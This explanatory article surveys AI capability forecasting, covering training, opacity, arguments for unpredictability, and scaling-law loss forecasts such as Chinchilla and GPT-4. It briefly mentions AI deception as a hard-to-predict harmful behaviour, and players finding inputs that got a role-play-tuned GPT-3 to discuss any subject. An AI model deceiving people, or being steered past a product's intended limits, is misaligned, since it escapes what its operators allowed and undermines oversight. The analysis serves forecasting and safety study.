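# Can people predict what the next AI models will be able to do? Opaque training and the methods of capability forecasting

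## How AI models are trained and what there is to predict

Capability forecasting is the attempt to say what an artificial intelligence (AI) model will be able to do before its developer has trained or released it. Most of these models are large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text one small piece at a time. Developers use forecasts to decide how large a model to train. Governments want them so that safeguards are ready before a dangerous ability appears. Forecasting is difficult because nobody writes down what a language model should do at each step, as programmers do for ordinary software. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that programmers specify only the procedure for learning from data, and people find out afterwards what the resulting model can do.

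### From text to a trained model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function arranged in layers, with a very large number of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. The weights start out random. In the first phase of training, called pretraining, a computer runs the network over a huge body of text split into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the text.

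The computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, in *microgpt*, fits the whole procedure into 200 lines of the programming language Python. His training text is a list of about 32,000 first names, and his tokens are the 26 letters plus a marker for the beginning and end of a name. Take the name "emma". After e, m and m the network gives 27 probabilities, one per token, and the right answer is "a". Suppose "a" had a probability of 0.5. The error at this point is then −ln 0.5, or 0.69. With a probability of 0.05 the error would be 3.0, and with a probability of 1 it would be zero. The average of these errors is the loss:

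$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the network gave to the *i*-th correct token. For every weight, the program calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. It then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and moves on to the next name. Karpathy's network has 4,192 weights. Random guessing among 27 tokens gives a loss of about 3.3. After 1,000 steps the loss falls to about 2.37, equivalent to random guessing among about eleven tokens. By then the network produces passable new names, such as "karia".

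Karpathy points out that developers train commercial models with the same core procedure and change only the quantities and the engineering. The training text contains trillions of tokens from a vocabulary of about 100,000, the model has hundreds of billions of weights, and training takes thousands of processors months. Developers measure this effort as training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token, so training a network of 67 billion weights on 1.5 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. By the same rule, Karpathy's network took a few hundred million at most. Many forecasts start from compute because a developer chooses it in advance and because loss falls in a regular way as compute grows. The formulas fitted to this decline are called scaling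 laws.

Pretraining produces a program that continues documents, and further training turns it into an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, describes the main methods of this post-training. Developers continue the training on chosen examples of the behaviour they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to the good ones. People can judge the answers, or, in mathematics and programming, a program can check them. Developers then build the model into a system with tools such as web search and software that lets it work through a task in many steps. According to the survey, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used. A forecast based only on pretraining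 compute therefore leaves out a growing share of the sources of improvement.

### Three kinds of opacity

The training procedure itself is not hidden. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, note that well-maintained code for it is public and that students in a first machine-learning course often write their own version. Anyone who has the trained network's file can also print out every weight, but the printout explains almost nothing about the network.

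Duede and Davey compare neural networks with the computer proof of the four colour theorem, which the mathematicians Appel and Haken produced in 1977. Their program checked 1,834 graphs by the steps a mathematician would take, only faster, and at any moment they could have said which graph it was on and what it was doing there. A neural network trained to judge the same graphs might make no mistakes on the examples used to test it, but nobody could say how it had judged any of them. Model opacity means that people cannot read from a network's weights what it has learned or why it gives a particular output. Even Karpathy's tiny network is opaque to a small degree. Names rarely have three consonants in a row, and the network's output mostly follows this pattern, but no line of the code and no single weight contains the rule.

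Learning opacity concerns the process that leads to the weights. The term comes from Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, who define it as a lack of understanding of how the weights change during training and of the phenomena that appear along the way. Full access does not cure it, since the designers of a network can record every step and still not know why training went as it did. Stein and Raidl trace it to properties that neural networks share with complex systems in nature:

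- The outcome depends on the random starting weights, so that a small difference at the start can grow into a large one, as with a ball set on the ridge of a roof.
- There is feedback, because each adjustment starts from the weights that earlier adjustments produced.
- The path also depends on the training data.

Removing these properties would change how the networks learn, so Stein and Raidl suspect that some of the opacity may be permanent. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how much these properties affect a finished model's abilities. Two training runs of the same network can produce quite different weights and still end with nearly the same loss.

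Philosophers use several terms to distinguish the training process from the trained model. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) lists some of them, including Boge's distinction between opacity about how a network learns and opacity about what it learns, and Søgaard's between "training-opacity" and "inference-opacity".

Secrecy is the most ordinary obstacle. *How the machine thinks*, an article on algorithms that classify and rank people, distinguished deliberate corporate or state secrecy from the opacity of machine learning itself. The secrets in AI development include the amount of compute, the make-up of the training data and the details of post-training. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure. The average was about 40 points, down from 58 the year before, and companies disclosed least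 about a group of subjects that included training data and training compute. Some of the fall may be due to changes in the index, since the researchers had revised the indicators and added companies they had not scored before. Individual cases are easier to interpret. AI21 Labs gave its training compute as 6.00 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025. Meta published no technical report for its flagship model Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Companies that release their models' weights for anyone to download can also score low on the index. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all do so, and they averaged 30 points.

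Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, follows the philosopher Paul Humphreys in treating opacity as relative to a person, so that a system is opaque to someone who does not know the elements relevant to explaining it. By that standard, a leading commercial model is opaque to an outside researcher on all three counts, and to the engineers who trained it on two. An outsider who wants to relate compute to ability may first have to estimate the compute, and any error in that estimate carries over into the forecast. Zednik adds that people in different roles need different knowledge, and he describes six roles, from the bank clerk who types in a loan application to the regulator who audits the system. He does not include forecasters, who may need to understand the weights or may be able to rely on regularities observed from outside.

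### Scores and capabilities

Most forecasts are about benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with rules for scoring the answers. Examples include GPQA, a collection of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. A score records how a model did on those tasks with particular instructions and tools. The model's capability is what it can do with good prompting, suitable tools and further training. A score can overstate or understate that capability.

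A test score can understate a model's abilities. CSET gives the example of a prompt that asks a model to "think step by step", which can make it much better at mathematical tasks without any change to the weights. Tests run before that discovery gave scores that were too low. In general, a test can establish that an ability is present but hardly that it is absent, because somebody may yet find a better way to bring it out. Bringing out a model's abilities is called elicitation.

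A test score can also overstate a model's ability. If the test questions were in the training data, the model may reproduce answers it could not have worked out, and Wan and colleagues found no company that adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with its tests. Even without any overlap, a score may be a poor guide to performance outside the test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which systems often do well in controlled tests but worse under real conditions because the tests leave out much of what makes real tasks hard.

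Researchers can test directly for the abilities people worry about, but these tests are slow. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had groups of researchers draw up plans for biological attacks, some with the help of a language model and some without, and then compared the plans. The participants spent hundreds of hours on the work. CSET notes that almost a year passed between the release of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and the completion of trials of this kind. Forecasters usually have to rely on quicker, less direct tests, so they have to predict both the score and how it relates to the underlying ability.

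### What there is to predict

"What will the next model be able to do?" is several questions, and some are much harder than others. In rough order of difficulty:

1. The loss of a planned model. Loss is an average over an enormous number of small predictions, so the oddities of single cases largely cancel out. Developers can also rehearse. Before a large run they train many smaller models to find the right settings, and those runs supply data for the forecast.

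2. The average score over many benchmarks. Averaging helps here too, but over dozens of tests at most, and post-training can shift many of the scores together. Somebody also has to choose which tests go into the average.

3. The score on one downstream task, that is, a task people care about for its own sake, such as writing code. CSET describes performance on single tasks as choppy where loss is smooth. Its example is three-digit addition, at which models did poorly until they reached a certain size and then did much better. How sudden such jumps really are depends in part on the scoring, and researchers dispute it.

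4. The date at which a named ability arrives. Here the forecaster needs the relation between scale and ability, which is a scientific matter, and also has to predict when a company will pay for a model of that scale, which is an economic one. Small errors in the level can become large errors in time. If a benchmark average rises by ten points a year, a forecast that is five points off misses the date by six months.

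5. Abilities that nobody has thought to test. There is no score for them and so no series of past scores to extend. CSET's verdict is flat: people cannot predict capabilities that they did not think to measure. The most a forecaster can do is estimate how often surprises of this sort turn up.

The order is not strict. When models have nearly reached an ability, its arrival date may be easier to predict than next year's score on an erratic benchmark. But success at predicting loss is not by itself evidence that anyone can predict the targets further down the list, and people who call AI progress "predictable" or "unpredictable" often don't specify which target they mean.

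### What counts as a scored forecast

A forecast has to be made before the result is known, but many findings in the field explain results after the fact. CSET points out that researchers devised smoother ways of scoring the addition task after they had seen the jump, so it is unclear whether anyone could have used them to predict it.

The forecast must also be specific enough to be proved wrong. "The next model will be much better at mathematics" is too vague. A usable version would give the benchmark, the tools and number of attempts allowed, the date or the training compute, and a range with a probability, such as an 80% chance of a score between 60 and 75. Over many forecasts, about four fifths of a forecaster's 80% ranges should contain the result. If only half do, the ranges were too narrow, however close the central guesses came.

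The formula for loss can also grade forecasters on yes-or-no questions. Someone who gave a probability of 0.8 to an event that happened gets a penalty of −ln 0.8, or 0.22, while someone who gave it 0.1 gets 2.3. Always answering 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.69 every time, and a forecaster who cannot beat that over a run of questions has added nothing. For benchmark scores, the simple baselines are that the next model will do as well as the best current one, or that last year's gain will repeat. The second can be surprisingly hard to beat when progress is steady, and an elaborate method that only matches it isn't worth the added complexity.

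Because new frontier models are few and slow to arrive, researchers often use a backtest, which applies a forecasting method to past models. They use only the data available before those models appeared, then compare the method's predictions with what happened. A backtest is much better than no check, but it is weaker evidence than a forecast recorded in advance, because whoever designed the method usually knew the results already and could have kept the version that fit them.

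## The argument that opaque training makes capabilities unpredictable

Many people conclude from the opacity of neural networks that nobody can know what the next model will be able to do. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. Developers do not design a model's abilities. They choose a network, a body of data and a training procedure, and the abilities come out of the training.
2. Nobody understands in detail how training produces the weights, and nobody can read the abilities off the weights afterwards.
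3. To predict what a system will be able to do, a person has to understand how it works or how it came about.

The argument's conclusion is that people can discover a model's abilities only by trying it out after training. The premises about design and opacity are well supported. The conclusion also depends on the premise that prediction requires understanding, which people who make the argument rarely state.

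### Who makes the argument

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2022), gave the best-known version of this argument. They argue that loss falls so regularly as models grow that a developer can invest in a larger model with some confidence, yet nobody can say beforehand which specific abilities it will have. They explain that both can be true because any one task is a tiny part of everything a model can output. Performance on that task can change abruptly while overall performance changes smoothly, just as daily weather is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

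Ganguli and colleagues base their argument partly on abilities that appeared suddenly in larger models and partly on undiscovered abilities in existing models. A language model accepts any text as input, so whole areas of competence can stay unknown until somebody enters text that requires them. For example, the makers of the video game AI Dungeon gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model released in 2020, extra training for fantasy role-play. Players found inputs that got it to discuss any subject, so they could use the full range of GPT-3's abilities through a product that seemed to have one purpose. Ganguli and colleagues infer that even after training, a model's creators and users may be unaware of most of its capabilities.

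Very little of this depends on opacity. The weather comparison is about statistics, and the point about inputs concerns how much there is to test. Even a fully readable program could have uses that nobody had tried.

In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, Bowman (2023) lists as separate points that models predictably become more capable with investment, that many important behaviours emerge unpredictably, and that experts cannot interpret the models' inner workings. He describes a laboratory that pays for a larger model as "buying a mystery box", because it can count on valuable new abilities but does not know which ones it will get or what preparations they will require. His best examples are two abilities of GPT-3. It could learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions, which researchers appear to have discovered only after training. It could also solve harder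 problems when asked to write out its reasoning, which researchers discovered several months after the public began using the model.

Bowman argues that capabilities are unpredictable by citing what people failed to foresee up to early 2023. He does not argue that these failures follow from the networks' opacity, and better methods can improve forecasts even if the networks stay as opaque as before.

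Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, makes this inference explicitly in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compares people who build generative AI to gardeners, who supply water, sunlight and a trellis but cannot predict the exact structure that grows. Because nobody understands the models' internal mechanisms, he argues, nobody can meaningfully predict harmful behaviour such as deception. This claim is about what a model will tend to do rather than what it can do, since a model may be able to deceive but hardly ever do so.

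His remedy, interpretability, also applies to finished models. It is the study of what happens inside a trained network, and Amodei compares its goal to a medical scan. He reports that researchers found over 30 million features, patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He believes that even a small model may contain a billion or more. A complete scan might show what dangerous knowledge a model has, but researchers could not use it to predict the next model's knowledge unless they also knew how training turns data into features. Learning opacity therefore limits forecasters more than model opacity does, and a scan would help with it only indirectly.

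### Yampolskiy's impossibility claim

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) claims to prove that nobody can precisely and consistently predict which actions a smarter-than-human system will take to reach its goals, even if they know the goals. He reasons that a person who could predict every decision of such a system could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the system. But the system is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict all its decisions.

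The proof shows less than it seems to, because a single wrong guess about one action is enough to make its claim true. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, a later survey of such results, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) acknowledge that the proof relies on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence and leaves room for imperfect predictions that are precise enough to use. They ask how much predictability would be sufficient but do not answer.

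The claim is also about actions and not about capabilities. Yampolskiy's own examples show the difference. The developers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, did not know which move it would make in a given position. They could predict that it would try to win, and it did. Chess players have a formula for this kind of forecast. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is

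$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A 400-point lead gives an expected score of about 0.91. Somebody who barely knows the rules can make that forecast from past results, even if they can't predict a single move. Yampolskiy cites the term "Vingean uncertainty", after the novelist Vernor Vinge, for the general pattern. As a program becomes more intelligent, observers grow less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final outcome.

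The proof does not depend on opacity either. Engineers wrote most of Deep Blue's rules for judging positions by hand, and they still could not predict its moves.

Yampolskiy also appeals to two results from computer science. Rice's theorem states that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. The theorem still allows a method that works on most of the networks developers train, or that is right nine times in ten. The second result, computational irreducibility, is that people cannot predict the complex behaviour of some programs without running them. But he reports that Israeli and Goldenfeld found irreducible physical processes whose large-scale behaviour they could predict while ignoring the small-scale details. In his conclusion he grants that people can typically predict the overall behaviour of an intelligent system without knowing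 the steps in between, which matters more for forecasting capabilities than Rice's theorem does.

### How unpredictable training is

The most careful defence of the premise about learning comes from Stein and Raidl, in their analysis of starting weights, feedback and training data.

They illustrate sensitivity to starting conditions with a formula that biologists use for the size of a population from one generation to the next:

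$$x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1-x_n)$$

A starting value of 0.51 gives 0.530 after ten steps, while 0.52 gives 0.996. In neural networks, they argue, the exact starting weights matter less than the strategy for choosing them, meaning the probability distribution from which the computer draws them. In one comparison they cite, the choice of strategy changed the error rate on test data by up to 12 percentage points, nearly as much as the whole field improved on ImageNet, the standard image-recognition contest, between 2012 and 2017. In another, a network learned its task under one strategy but not the other. These effects are large, but they matter more to someone designing a new kind of network than to a forecaster, because developers choose the strategy and can keep it the same from one model to the next.

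Feedback is visible in the rule for adjusting a weight. In simplified form, the new value of weight *i* is

$$w_i^{(n+1)} = w_i^{(n)} - \epsilon\, g_i(w^{(n)})$$

where *ε* sets the size of the step and *g<sub>i</sub>* is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. The slope depends on all the current weights together. Each weight's adjustment therefore depends on the others, and then changes the conditions for their next adjustment. For systems like this, mathematicians often cannot find a formula that gives the state at a later time. Researchers have to run the training and watch, and they take on the usual problems of experimental science, including badly defined concepts and results that other people cannot reproduce.

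The clearest example of sensitivity to data is an experiment in which researchers altered one training image too slightly for a person to see. The trained network then gave different answers on 16 of 30 test images. The researchers designed the alteration to cause errors, so the experiment shows how large the effect can be, but not its typical size.

Stein and Raidl suspect that some of this opacity is permanent, and they are probably right about the exact path of the weights. It is much less clear that the same is true of capabilities. Their analysis covers networks trained on labelled examples, and most of their cases are image classifiers. They also suggest that finding the right level of coarseness for descriptions may be a promising way to study machine learning. In the standard model of predators and prey, for example, nobody can derive a useful formula for the fate of each animal,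 but mathematicians can describe how the two populations rise and fall.

Knowing the population formula's starting value only roughly is not enough to predict where the sequence will be after fifty steps, but its long-run statistics are known exactly. From almost any starting value, the results average 0.5 over the long run, and about a fifth of them are above 0.9. The question for forecasters is whether a model's abilities behave like the position in the sequence or like the average.

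*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, 2026) argues that a theory it calls "learning mechanics" is emerging from several lines of research, and that this theory mostly describes coarse statistics of training and emphasises numerical predictions that experiments could refute. If this is right, people may learn a great deal about the outcome of training without ever being able to follow individual weights. But the theory is unfinished, and even a good theory of average performance might not let a developer predict when a model will learn to find security holes in software.

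### Predicting without understanding

Prediction does not always require understanding. In the seventeenth century Robert Boyle found that halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure, and engineers could rely on this long before anyone could explain it by the motion of molecules. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) uses the history of such laws to show that people can find regularities before they can explain them. It also notes that people still debate whether the laws of heat follow from molecular behaviour alone, because some quantities in the derivation have to come from experiment. Knowing the parts may not be enough to predict the whole, so even a full account of a network's weights might not let forecasters predict what it can do.

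Life insurers routinely make predictions without explanations. If an insurer has 10,000 customers who each have a 1% chance of dying this year, it expects 100 deaths and can be about 95% sure that the number will be between 80 and 120, even though it doesn't know who will die or of what.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, draws the same distinction for neural networks. People can make predictions by deducing them from mathematics or by discovering regularities, and deep learning has some regularities, such as that performance tends to improve with compute. The argument from opacity leaves out this second method.

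The route has limits, though, and the insurance example shows one of them. The calculation works because the customers' deaths are mostly independent of one another. In an epidemic they are not, and a large number of customers no longer protects the insurer. Something similar applies to an average over benchmarks. Suppose the forecasts for *n* benchmarks each have a typical error of *σ* points, and any two of the errors have a correlation of *ρ*. The typical error of the average is then

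$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If a forecaster predicts scores on 50 benchmarks with a typical error of 10 points each, the error in the average score is 1.4 points when the errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, an illustrative figure, the error in the average is 5.6 points, and adding more benchmarks hardly reduces it. A new training method can cause correlated errors by raising many scores at once.

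Correlation also helps explain why a narrow ability can be hard to forecast even when its test has thousands of questions. Every problem in a three-digit addition test requires the same procedure. A model that learns the procedure is likely to start getting most of the problems right at around the same point, so averaging over them removes little of the uncertainty. Scores on a test of many unrelated skills should be easier to forecast, even if each skill is as hard to predict as addition.

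The other limit is that regularities hold only within a certain range, and often nobody knows where it ends. Boyle's law fails when a gas is close to turning into a liquid. Measurements on a thin gas do not show this, but a physicist who knows that molecules attract one another has reason to expect it. Nguyen observes that predictions in deep learning typically hold only in closely related settings, whereas the same law of gravity covers a falling stone and the orbit of the Moon. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, describes how a network may classify medical scans as cancerous from non-medical information left in the images by mistake. Its score on further scans from the same source would be easy to predict. The prediction would fail on scans without that information, and a person who did not know what the network had learned would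 not expect this.

Opacity therefore does make forecasting harder, a weaker conclusion than the original but a much better supported one. Forecasters can use a regularity without understanding it, but they get little warning of where it will stop holding.

### Whether averages are any use for safety

A defender of the original argument can reply that safety decisions depend on predicting specific abilities. Officials deciding whether to restrict a model want to know whether it could help a novice produce a pathogen or break into a power company's network, not whether its average score rose by five points. Ganguli and colleagues worry about harmful abilities of this kind, which are absent in small models and present in large ones. A single surprise also matters more here than in insurance, because an insurer can absorb one unexpected death, while one unexpected ability to help with biological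 weapons could be a disaster.

This is a good objection to anyone who offers predictable loss as reassurance. It does not support the premise that prediction requires understanding, because "specific" is a matter of degree. Insurers, for example, have separate tables for age groups and for smokers. An attack on a computer network takes many steps and several skills, so errors in forecasting the separate skills may partly cancel out. If the whole attack depends on one difficult step, however, they won't. Only data on the task can show which is the case.

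Rough forecasts can also be enough for safety decisions. If a developer has good grounds to estimate a 2% chance that its next model will pass a dangerous-capability test, it can plan differently than if the estimate were 40%, and it can make either estimate without knowing the model's exact score. But to trust the estimate, the developer needs someone to have checked similar forecasts against results.

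### Opaque to whom, and about what

The word "opaque" hides some of these differences. The philosopher Paul Humphreys treats opacity as relative to a person and a moment in time. He calls a process *essentially* opaque to a person who could not possibly know all of its relevant elements. Zednik points out that Humphreys means a practical impossibility due to limited time, money and computing power, so better tools can reduce this opacity.

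Humphreys later applied the idea to neural networks. As Ratti reconstructs his argument, people don't know the relevant details of how a network builds its internal representations, or what those representations refer to. Humphreys feared that scientists who rely on such networks would lose control of their own research. Ratti thinks this is too pessimistic, because scientists still control other important components of the system and because control comes in degrees.

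Which elements are relevant depends on the question. A person may need to know a network's internal representations to explain why it gave a particular answer, but the amounts of compute and data and the results of smaller runs may be enough to forecast its loss. An engineer who has those figures can therefore find the network fairly transparent when forecasting its loss, even if it is opaque when they try to explain its answers. The network is opaque in both respects to an outsider who lacks the figures.

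The outsider's difficulty is secrecy, which has a different remedy. Developers could publish the figures at any time, or a law could require them to. One could test how much secrecy matters by giving outside forecasters the developer's records and having them forecast again. Any error this removes was due to secrecy, while the rest may come from opacity, chance or a poor method.

### What would support the argument

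A missed forecast shows that opacity makes capabilities unpredictable only if the forecasters had the developer's records and still did no better than a simple baseline, such as assuming that last year's gain will repeat. There should also be some sign that understanding the network's internals would have helped. The relevant evidence depends on what is being forecast.

| Target of the forecast | What would support the argument | What would count against it |
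|---|---|---|
| Loss of a planned model | Large runs often end outside the ranges that developers recorded beforehand from small runs | The recorded ranges hold, including for much larger models |
| Average over many benchmarks | Errors are strongly correlated, so the average is hardly easier to predict than a single score | Errors mostly cancel, and forecasts beat last year's gain |
| Score on one downstream task | Results from smaller models give no useful information about larger ones, however researchers score the task | Some measure chosen in advance predicts the larger model's score |
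| Date at which an ability arrives | Forecasts miss badly even after forecasters learn when models of each size will appear | Most of the error comes from wrong guesses about spending and release dates |
| Abilities nobody has tested | Users keep finding important abilities long after release, and the number varies widely between models | Surprises are rare, or arrive at a steady rate that people can plan for |

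Nobody can forecast a particular ability without having thought of it, so part of the argument is true by definition for abilities that nobody has tested. It is not yet known whether opacity is also to blame, but researchers could test this. They could examine a finished model's internal workings, predict an ability that no user has yet brought out, and check whether the model has it. If they succeeded regularly, that would show that opacity had been hiding such abilities. To help forecast the next model's abilities, they would have to examine smaller networks in the same way and predict what a larger one will learn.

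## Predicting training loss

A new model's loss is the most predictable of the things people try to forecast about it. Developers fit a formula to the losses of small models and use it to calculate the loss of a model too expensive to train as an experiment.

### The formula

The best-known version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

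$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. The other five letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Each term stands for a different source of error:

- *E* is the loss that no model could avoid. Nobody can be sure which word follows "she ordered a", so even an ideal predictor would make some errors on ordinary text.
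- *A*/*N*<sup>α</sup> is the extra loss from having a limited number of weights.
- *B*/*D*<sup>β</sup> is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

The model-size and data terms are power laws, so each doubling of model size or data shrinks the corresponding term by a fixed proportion. If α is 0.35, doubling the number of weights cuts the model-size term by a little over a fifth. The data term doesn't change, so a developer who keeps doubling the model's size without adding text reduces the loss by less each time.

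To estimate the constants, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion weights, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. A fitting program starts from a guess at the five constants, calculates the loss the formula gives for every run, and compares it with the loss the researchers measured. It then adjusts the constants to reduce the mismatch. The program can get stuck at a poor solution, so the researchers run it from many starting guesses and keep the best result.

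In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues later re-estimated the constants from part of the same data. They estimated the unavoidable loss, *E*, at 1.8172. Their estimates were 482.01 for *A* and 0.3478 for α in the model-size term, and 2085.43 for *B* and 0.3658 for β in the data term.

For a model with 1 billion weights and 20 billion training tokens, the model-size term is 0.357 and the data term is 0.356, so the predicted loss is 2.53. A planned model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens has 70 times as much of each, so training it takes 4,900 times the compute. The model-size term falls to 0.081 and the data term to 0.075, which gives a predicted loss of 1.97. More than nine tenths of that loss is unavoidable. The calculation takes a few seconds and requires no knowledge of what either network has learned, but it assumes that the constants still hold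 at the larger scale.

### How a clean curve misled developers

Loss forecasting became popular after Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained networks with 768 to 1.5 billion weights and found that loss fell as a power law of compute over a hundred-million-fold range. The exponent was about 0.05, so ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11%. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys later work and finds that nearly all studies fitting a simple power law report about the same exponent.

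Kaplan and colleagues also found that, within wide limits, many details of a network's design have little effect on its loss. When they varied the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed only slightly. This helps explain why people can forecast loss without understanding the network.

However, Kaplan and colleagues wrongly concluded from their curves that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large but use only 1.8 times as much data. In the next two years, developers built models with 175 billion to 530 billion weights and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, each by a factor of about three for ten times the compute.

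They tested this with a new model. They worked at DeepMind, which had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, on 300 billion tokens. They calculated that the best model for the same compute would have between 40 billion and 70 billion weights, so they trained one with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens and named it Chinchilla. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0%. Under the re-estimated formula, Gopher has a loss of 2.00 and Chinchilla 1.97, and over 70% of Gopher's avoidable loss comes from a shortage of data.

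Kaplan and colleagues' curves fitted their own runs well, but the way they had trained and measured the small models distorted the results. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the adjustments to the weights over the course of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for every run, which made training on smaller amounts of data look less effective than it was. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reviews work by other researchers who found further causes. For example, Kaplan and colleagues did not count the weights that represent the vocabulary, which make up a larger share of a small network than of a large one. An error that is bigger in small models than in large ones changes the slope of the fitted line, but the line can still look straight.

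### Errors in the corrected formula

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula also had a problem. Besiroglu and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI did not have the original data, so they used the position and colour of the dots in a published chart to recover the size, compute and loss of 240 runs. The published formula fitted these runs badly, for two reasons.

One was that Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print. *D* is so large that this inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical run. The other was that their fitting program had stopped before it reached the best solution. They had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, and the result was small enough to meet the program's condition for stopping. The original researchers confirmed this.

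The early stop also made the results look far too certain. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that determines how fast model size should grow with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range this narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. They estimated that the range should have been about 50 times as wide.

The error had little practical effect. The faulty fit implied about 70 training tokens per weight, but Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla at about 20, the ratio their two other methods gave. The re-estimated formula also gives about 20, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* finds that the guidance holds under various changes to the analysis.

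The error is more worrying for forecasting. For the model with 1 billion weights and 20 billion tokens, Hoffmann and colleagues' unrounded constants predict a loss of 2.53, the same as the re-estimated formula. For a model of Chinchilla's size, they predict 1.92, while the re-estimated formula gives 1.97. Loss falls so slowly at this scale that, by the re-estimated formula, getting from 1.97 to 1.92 would take about ten times the compute. Two formulas that agree on a small run can therefore differ on a large one by as much compute as several years of investment would add.

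Better curve-fitting programs don't fully solve this. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the formula to each of four published sets of training runs in the standard way. They then searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. Depending on the data set, the compute needed to reach the same loss differed between the extreme curves by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of this spread was due to poor fitting, since the standard method had missed the best possible match by 2% to 180%. But on artificial data, two curves that were both within 1% of the best match still differed by a factor of 75.

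Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend that forecasters report the whole range of losses that near-optimal fits allow, and they provide an algorithm guaranteed not to miss any. This range shows which losses the data don't rule out, but not how likely each one is, so it can't replace an 80% range, which forecasters can be scored on. It is still much better than a single curve with no range.

### The forecast of GPT-4's loss

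The most famous loss forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI used a simpler formula with compute, *C*, as the only input:

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

The constant *c* is again the loss that no amount of compute removes, and *b* is negative. OpenAI fitted the formula to models it had trained in the same way as GPT-4 but with at most 1/10,000 of the compute. It measured loss on its internal code, which was not in the training data. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and reports that the forecast was highly accurate.

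This is impressive because the extrapolation covers a factor of 10,000 in compute, far more than the factor of 300 that Mlodozeniec and Frei examined. It helped that OpenAI had only three constants to estimate, and that its small models spanned a factor of about a million in compute, starting at about a ten-billionth of GPT-4's. OpenAI had also worked to make its training methods behave predictably at every scale, because tuning a model as large as GPT-4 by trial and error was not feasible. The regularity was partly a result of this engineering, so a developer with less consistent methods might not see it.

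The forecast has two weaknesses as evidence. OpenAI published it together with the result, as a line on a chart, with no range and no figures for GPT-4's size or compute, so nobody outside the company can measure its accuracy. It is also a single success that the company chose to publish. If other developers have made forecasts that failed, they had little reason to announce them. The forecast is evidence against the claim that opaque training makes loss unpredictable, but it doesn't show how often such forecasts are right. OpenAI also forecast some of GPT-4's scores on a coding test, and it acknowledged that certain capabilities remain hard to predict.

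### Forecasting a run that has already started

A much larger test covers the easier problem of predicting the rest of a run from its beginning. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 real training runs from public records, including pretraining, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and reinforcement learning. Each forecaster received the first 20% of a run's curve and had to predict the curve at eight later points. The language models among the forecasters also got the run's settings, a description and excerpts from the training code.

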